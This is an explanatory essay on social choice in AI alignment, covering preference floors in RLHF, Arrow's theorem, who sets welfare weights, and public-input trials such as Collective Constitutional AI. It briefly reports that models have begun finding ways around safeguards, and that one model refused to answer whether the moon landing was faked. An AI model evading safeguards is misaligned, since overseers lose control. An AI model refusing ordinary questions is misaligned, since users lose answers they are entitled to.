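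With a floor, the developer first decides what outcome is acceptable, and the weights follow from that decision. Income weights work in the opposite order, starting from a view about how much a dollar matters to different people. A rule that nobody should do worse than a coin toss may be easier to explain to the public than a rule that some people's preferences count for 1.125 times as much. The extra weight also shows how much protecting the minority lowers the average. In the example, it adds 0.0125 to the minority's combined weight of 0.1, so raising the floor by one unit would lower the average by 0.0125, as long as the same trade-off remained available.

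### Intensity and honesty

Wojtowicz and colleagues also explain RLHF's results in the table. When developers train on the same mix of questions that users ask, RLHF has the same effect on welfare as letting a randomly chosen annotator answer each question, with that person's inconsistency included. If annotators always chose the option they preferred and were equally likely to label each question, the result would be the rule in the second row, which social choice theorists call a *random dictatorship*.

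A random dictatorship is *strategyproof*, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, because it ignores how strongly people feel. A rule that counts intensity gives people a reason to exaggerate. If the minority in the example claimed to prefer B by 8 units instead of 4, the sum would favour B outright. This is a reason to treat preferences as votes, though it matters less when annotators judge ordinary answers and have little to gain from lying.

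A random dictatorship ignores how strongly people feel, so in theory it can lose almost all of the achievable welfare when a small group feels strongly and a large majority mildly disagrees. In data on real preferences, Wojtowicz and colleagues found that it lost 16% of the highest possible total welfare for kidney allocation, 26% for chatbot answers, 31% for distributing donated food and 42% for trolley problems, in which people decide whom a vehicle should spare.

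### The test on 2,387 annotators

To study chatbot answers, Wojtowicz and colleagues used the Community Alignment dataset, which contains over 200,000 choices by people in five countries. They kept the 2,387 annotators who had made at least 20 choices, reduced each answer to 15 features, and estimated each annotator's preferences separately. They then calculated each person's welfare under different rules.

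The utilitarian, RLHF and strategyproof rules harmed some annotators, meaning that those annotators would have done better if the model had picked between the two answers at random. Adding a floor removed all losses below the chosen level. The average fell as the floor got closer to zero, mostly because of protecting a small number of annotators whose preferences conflicted with everyone else's.

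Floors remove losses by design, so the important findings are that the other rules harmed people and that protecting a few of them caused most of the reduction in total benefit. But a person who dislikes the model's style slightly more often than they like it counts as harmed, although they may have lost nothing important. The study does not show that anyone suffered a loss comparable to $8,000 or to kidney damage.

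The floors also may not have protected the right people. The researchers estimated 15 numbers per annotator from an average of 57 choices each, which is not much data. The estimates correctly predicted 74.5% of the choices set aside for testing. When the researchers let preferences depend on the squares of the features as well, the new estimates of each person's welfare correlated at 0.79 with the old ones. That is close enough to support the overall pattern, but some people could easily move from one side of a floor to the other. Errors in the estimates can also make someone's tastes look more unusual than they are, so a floor may give extra weight to differences that are partly noise.

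### What a floor on preferences leaves out

The guarantee depends on preferences being linear in the chosen features. If those features leave out something that matters to a person, the floor does not protect it. Developers can add features, but each addition requires more data per person. Adding squared terms improved predictions on the kidney data, where people had made about 480 choices each, but worsened them on the food and trolley data, which had 45 and 69 choices per person.

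A floor also applies only to the expected mix of questions. In the two-question example, the minority's welfare is 0 because the two questions are equally common. If the second question rose to 90% of use and the model kept giving the same answers, the minority's welfare would fall to −0.8. A developer would have to check usage after release and retrain the model when the mix changed.

The larger problem is that training uses annotators' choices to measure the welfare of everyone the model affects. An annotator with kidney disease may not know that the painkiller is dangerous and may pick the shorter answer. Other affected people are not in the sample at all. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that in ordinary RLHF, a reward fitted to labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors does not represent society's preferences. Even a random sample of 2,387 people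 has a 9% chance of missing a group that makes up one person in 1,000. A group of ten in a million would almost certainly be absent, so no floor would apply to it.

Including those ten people would help only with losses caused by the model's answers. If they are translators, they may rate the model's translations highly and lose their clients because those translations are good.

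## Who chooses the weights, groups and limits

The annotators' choices could not show that those ten translators belong in the total, so a developer who wanted to count them would have to decide to do so. Every distributional check depends on decisions about whose losses count, what to compare them with and how much weight they get. Even who belongs in the total is open to dispute. Kasy (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI*, asks whether to count a country's citizens, everyone who lives there or all living people, and whether to include future generations and animals.

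In version A of the 1,000-person case, these choices can change the total by hundreds of thousands of dollars.

| Choice | Total |
|---|---|
| Count everyone equally and compare with today | +$19,000 |
| Leave out the ten losers because they live abroad | +$99,000 |
| Compare with a world where a rival's system causes the same losses and gives each winner $90 | +$9,900 |
| Count everyone, compare with today and weight by income (η = 1) | −$207,600 |

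More data about the deployment would not tell an evaluator which row to use.

### Arrow's theorem

Voting is one way to avoid imposing a single person's judgement. Suppose a user, a translator and a taxpayer must choose between releasing a system, releasing it with a publicly financed compensation fund, and holding it back. The taxpayer would prefer to hold it back, and objects most to paying for the fund.

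| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Release | Release with fund | Hold back |
| Translator | Release with fund | Hold back | Release |
| Taxpayer | Hold back | Release | Release with fund |

Release beats the fund by two votes to one, the fund beats holding back by the same margin, and holding back beats release, also by two to one. Whichever option the three choose, two of them would prefer the same alternative. If they vote on two options first and then vote between the winner and the third, the third option wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result.

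In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this problem goes far beyond majority voting. He looked for a rule that could turn any set of individual rankings into one consistent ranking and that also met three conditions:

- *Pareto*: if everyone prefers one option to another, the rule ranks it higher.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
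- *No dictator*: no single person's preferences always prevail.

With three or more options and a finite number of people, no such rule exists.

The same three voters show why. Suppose a rule meets the first two conditions, and the user and the translator always get their way when they agree. Both prefer the fund to holding back, so the rule ranks the fund higher. If it also ranks release above holding back, the user has prevailed alone, because the other two prefer holding back. If it does not, it must rank the fund above release, and the translator has prevailed alone. By independence, that person would win the same comparison whatever anyone thought of the third option, and a further step extends this power to every pair of options. Repeating the argument shrinks any group that always gets its way to one person. By the Pareto condition, all the voters together are such a group, so one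 of them must be a dictator.

Practical voting rules violate at least one of Arrow's requirements. The Borda count violates independence, which is why adding a clumsy paraphrase can change which answer a reward model ranks highest. Majority voting works if people's preferences are similar enough. For example, if the taxpayer's second choice were the fund, the fund would beat both alternatives. But nobody can count on such agreement when some people could lose their livelihoods.

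### Sen's way out

Arrow's rules use only rankings, which do not show whether release would hurt the translator more than the fund would hurt the taxpayer. Sen showed that allowing comparisons of well-being between people opens a way out of the impossibility. Suppose everyone's well-being could be scored on a common scale:

| | User | Translator | Taxpayer | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
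| Release | 10 | 2 | 6 | 18 | 2 |
| Release with fund | 9 | 8 | 5 | 22 | 5 |
| Hold back | 7 | 7 | 7 | 21 | 7 |

Each person still ranks the options as before, but the cycle is gone. Adding up the scores favours the fund, while maximin favours holding back, and neither rule makes anyone a dictator.

Someone now has to choose the rule and set the scale. If the taxpayer's points counted double, holding back would beat the fund 28 to 27. A rough scale may be enough, as in Sen's example of Nero, because the fund has the highest total as long as the taxpayer's points count for less than 1.5 times as much as the others'.

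### Who could set the comparison

At present, the AI company mostly makes these choices. It knows its system best and can act before a release. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also describes the company's rules as a public reference point that people can critique and help improve. The main weakness is a conflict of interest, since a company can make its product look better by giving less weight to the people who lose out. Publishing the rules also doesn't give outsiders any power over them. An article in Lawfare points out that there is no inclusive process for contesting the documents that set a model's values, even though a model that puts its user's goals first may harm other people.

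A legislature or regulator has a public mandate and can make its choice binding. According to LawAI, regulators are likely to target companies' model constitutions because these documents shape how models behave. But elected governments also change policy. The United States dropped its income weights after about fifteen months. A small group that bears a concentrated loss, such as ten translators, also has little electoral influence because it has few votes, and any members who live abroad have none.

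Lockwood and Weinzierl inferred weights from existing taxes, which avoids asking anyone for a new judgement. But Kasy describes weights inferred from policy as a measure of "effective social power", which may have little to do with fairness.

A randomly selected panel can represent the public without needing to win elections or make a profit, and its members have time to learn about the question. But it may include none of the people who lose. In the worked case, a panel of 40 drawn from the 1,000 people would have a 66% chance of including none of the ten losers. If it included one, that person would still need to persuade the other 39 members.

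The people affected could choose, since they know most about their own losses and have to live with the decision. They are easiest to identify inside an institution. People Powered's *Who Should Decide the Future of AI?* describes six universities that let students help make the rules on AI. A university knows who its students are, but nobody has a list of the translators whom a general-purpose model will affect. The winners are also affected, so if 990 people gain and 10 lose, the winners would outvote the losers. Giving the losers extra votes would protect them, but somebody would have to decide how many, and people might exaggerate their losses to get more.

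In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue that the weights given to different groups should also be decided democratically, perhaps by a deliberative council advised by experts. Someone must still choose the council, but the proposal separates the choice of weights from the decision about a particular product, which makes it harder to pick weights that produce a preferred result.

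### When companies asked the public

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained on rules that members of the public wrote. The researchers, from the Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic, recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The filter made the answers more useful, but it also excluded people who might lose work to AI and had not followed the subject.

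Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers had removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, 275 remained. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted, and the researchers ranked each statement by its *group-aware consensus*:

GAC = (share of group 1 who agree) × (share of group 2 who agree).

A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to be included. With two groups of equal size, a statement supported by 86% of each group would pass, at 0.74. A statement with the same average support, but 100% in one group and 72% in the other, would narrowly fail, at 0.72. The score therefore depends on how support is distributed between groups, and the formula is designed to stop a majority from overriding a smaller group.

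However, this scoring method protects only groups that the software finds. If the two groups had 600 and 400 members, and only ten people, all in the smaller one, objected to a statement because it would ruin them, the statement would still score 0.975.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability, and scored about the same on language and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that the landing was real, while Anthropic's refused to answer. On political questions, the public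 model's answers were slightly further from the views of every American political group, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion.

The trial shows that public input can change a model without making it less capable. It provides much less evidence about setting weights, because the researchers gave every principle in the constitution the same weight and left the model to resolve conflicts between them. They also had no direct test of whether the model followed its constitution.

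OpenAI consulted the public on its Model Spec but made the final decisions itself. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four answers to each of several prompts. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. OpenAI used the disagreements to draft changes to the Model Spec and reviewed them internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. It did not check the final proposals with the participants.

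The 80% is also an average, so it could mean that everyone disagrees with one ranking in five or that a fifth of the participants disagree with every ranking. OpenAI acknowledges that disagreements between participants can show where no single default will satisfy everyone, but this round of work focused on the preferences participants shared.

More recent exercises have given people time to discuss the issues. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that in November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India read briefing materials, questioned experts and debated AI agents in small groups. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part. Participants were cautious about using agents for medical and financial tasks, but became more open to it with safeguards such as user approval before a final action. The lab's announcement names no product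 change that followed. The guiding questions in Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them, so the forum was not designed to ask who might lose work to an agent.

Deliberation about public rules has used similar methods. For *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, the Stanford lab asked 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to consider Colorado's law on automated decisions in October 2025, and compared their views with those of control groups. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends discussing how their local government should use AI. They approved 35 of the more than 50 recommendations proposed, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. A county government can more easily turn such recommendations into binding rules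 than a citizen panel at an AI company can, but those rules apply only to the county government's own use of AI.

### Kasy's argument about control

In the company trials, the public gave advice and the company decided what to do with it. Maximilian Kasy, an economist at Oxford, thinks this is the central problem. He argues that an AI system maximises a measurable objective, but people have different objectives, so almost any choice benefits some people and harms others. The people who control the data, computing power, expertise and energy that AI needs choose the objective. If they run profit-maximising companies, ethical appeals will change little unless ethical behaviour is also profitable. Kasy concludes that the people affected need both a share of control over the objective and the resources to pursue it.

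*The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (Kasy, 2026) uses health insurance to explain why individual rights over data are not enough. Suppose patients agree to share their records under strong privacy protection, and an insurer learns to predict a disease from publicly available information. The insurer can then refuse to cover everyone it expects to develop the disease, including people who never shared their data. Each patient's decision to share may be reasonable, because withholding one record would hardly change the prediction. No individual could have prevented this concentrated loss by refusing consent, and the algorithm would have worked as the insurer intended.

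As alternatives, Kasy favours *sortition*, the random selection of people to deliberate and decide, and *liquid democracy*, in which people can vote on each issue or delegate their vote to anyone they choose. Neither requires participants to understand neural networks. Autor (2026), reviewing Kasy's book, compares the decision to voting on who should have right of way at a crosswalk, which does not require knowing how to build a car.

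Autor finds the argument largely persuasive but notes that Kasy does not fully address whether it is specific to AI or applies to concentrated corporate power in general. Autor answers by drawing on Kasy's comparison with the enclosure of common land, which raised agricultural productivity while impoverishing small farmers. AI companies have similarly trained their models on work that illustrators, translators and many others put online without expecting it to help replace them.

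Tao (2026), in *From Democratic Control to Generative Risk*, criticises Kasy's book for focusing on predictive AI and possibly understating the importance of explaining how complex systems reach their results. If nobody can tell what objective a model has learned, voting on the intended one gives the public less control than it seems. Kasy is right that many disputes concern the objective itself, but models can also behave in ways nobody chose. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, note that models have begun to find ways around safeguards. They propose a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments, partly because the evaluators companies bring in still judge risks against thresholds those companies define.

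### Speed, capture and organised groups

Public participation takes time. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, describe people's limited attention as a basic constraint on deliberation, and study AI agents that deliberate on their users' behalf. Such agents might let far more people take part, but an agent that misunderstood its user, or reflected its developer's interests, would recreate the problem participation was meant to solve, which is that decisions may not reflect the views of the people they affect.

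A simpler solution is for a panel to choose the weights and limits in advance. The panel could spend several weekends deciding what one person may lose without compensation, and companies could then take a day to apply that limit to each release. The panel would need to meet again only if circumstances changed or a case arose that the rules did not cover.

Capture is harder to prevent, because whoever organises the process can influence the result without changing any votes. Huang and colleagues wrote the first 21 statements and decided which later ones to remove. OpenAI chose the prompts. Stanford's lab asked academics and civil society groups to check its briefing materials for balance. This is a useful safeguard, but it does not determine who chooses the questions.

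Bachmann and colleagues suggest that advocacy groups or regulators could represent the public on technical matters. Organised groups can provide expertise, but not everyone who loses has a group to represent them. Translators may have a professional association, but young people whom no employer has hired probably do not know who else is in their position. Liquid democracy, which lets people delegate their votes, has a related weakness because well-known people may collect thousands of votes. Random selection is less prone to such unequal influence because no organisation can send its own members. It tends to miss small groups, so organisers could reserve places for likely losers or require the panel to hear from them.

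These objections count against badly designed participation more than against participation itself. Companies and legislatures are also open to capture, and a company that decides alone gives no say to people who stand to lose but are not organised.

### Reporting a decision under several rules

Sometimes every plausible choice leads to the same decision, so it does not matter who chooses. An evaluator can check this by reporting the results under several weights and limits together. The table shows these results for version A, version B, and version B with a fund that repays half of each loss and costs each winner about $40. The weighted totals use the full calculation and are stated in terms of what a dollar is worth to someone who earns $60,000.

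| Rule | Version A | Version B | Version B, half repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | +$19,000 | +$19,000 | +$19,000 |
| Income weights, η = 1 | −$207,600 | +$13,100 | +$17,600 |
| Income weights, η = 2 | −$1,101,200 | +$6,500 | +$16,100 |
| Floor of $15,000 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Cap of 10% of income | Fails | Fails | Passes |

Version A passes only with equal weights, so anyone who wants to approve it has to defend counting a poor person's dollar the same as everyone else's and explain why individual losses should not be capped. Whether version B passes depends on the cap. Further research on η would not settle that, because the remaining disagreement is about whether a person should have to lose 13% of a year's income for other people's benefit. If half of each loss is repaid, version B passes every rule in the table, so people who disagree about those rules can still agree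 to go ahead.

But the choice of rules matters too. Even the half-repaid version fails maximin, because the lowest income still falls from $60,000 to $56,000. A company that chose its rules after seeing the results could leave maximin out. Agreement among the rules would be more convincing if a panel or regulator fixed the list beforehand.

Agreement also cannot correct a biased comparison. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) examined a simulation that compared a central economic planner with two kinds of market, using randomly chosen weights on eleven kinds of harm. The planner did better under every set of weights. But the simulation let only the planner use information about how industries supply one another, fixed the planner's rights violations at zero, and left about 41% of sectors without firms in a typical run. Changing the weights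 could not reveal these advantages. Similarly, if an evaluator's records omitted the ten losers in version A, the deployment would pass every rule in the table.
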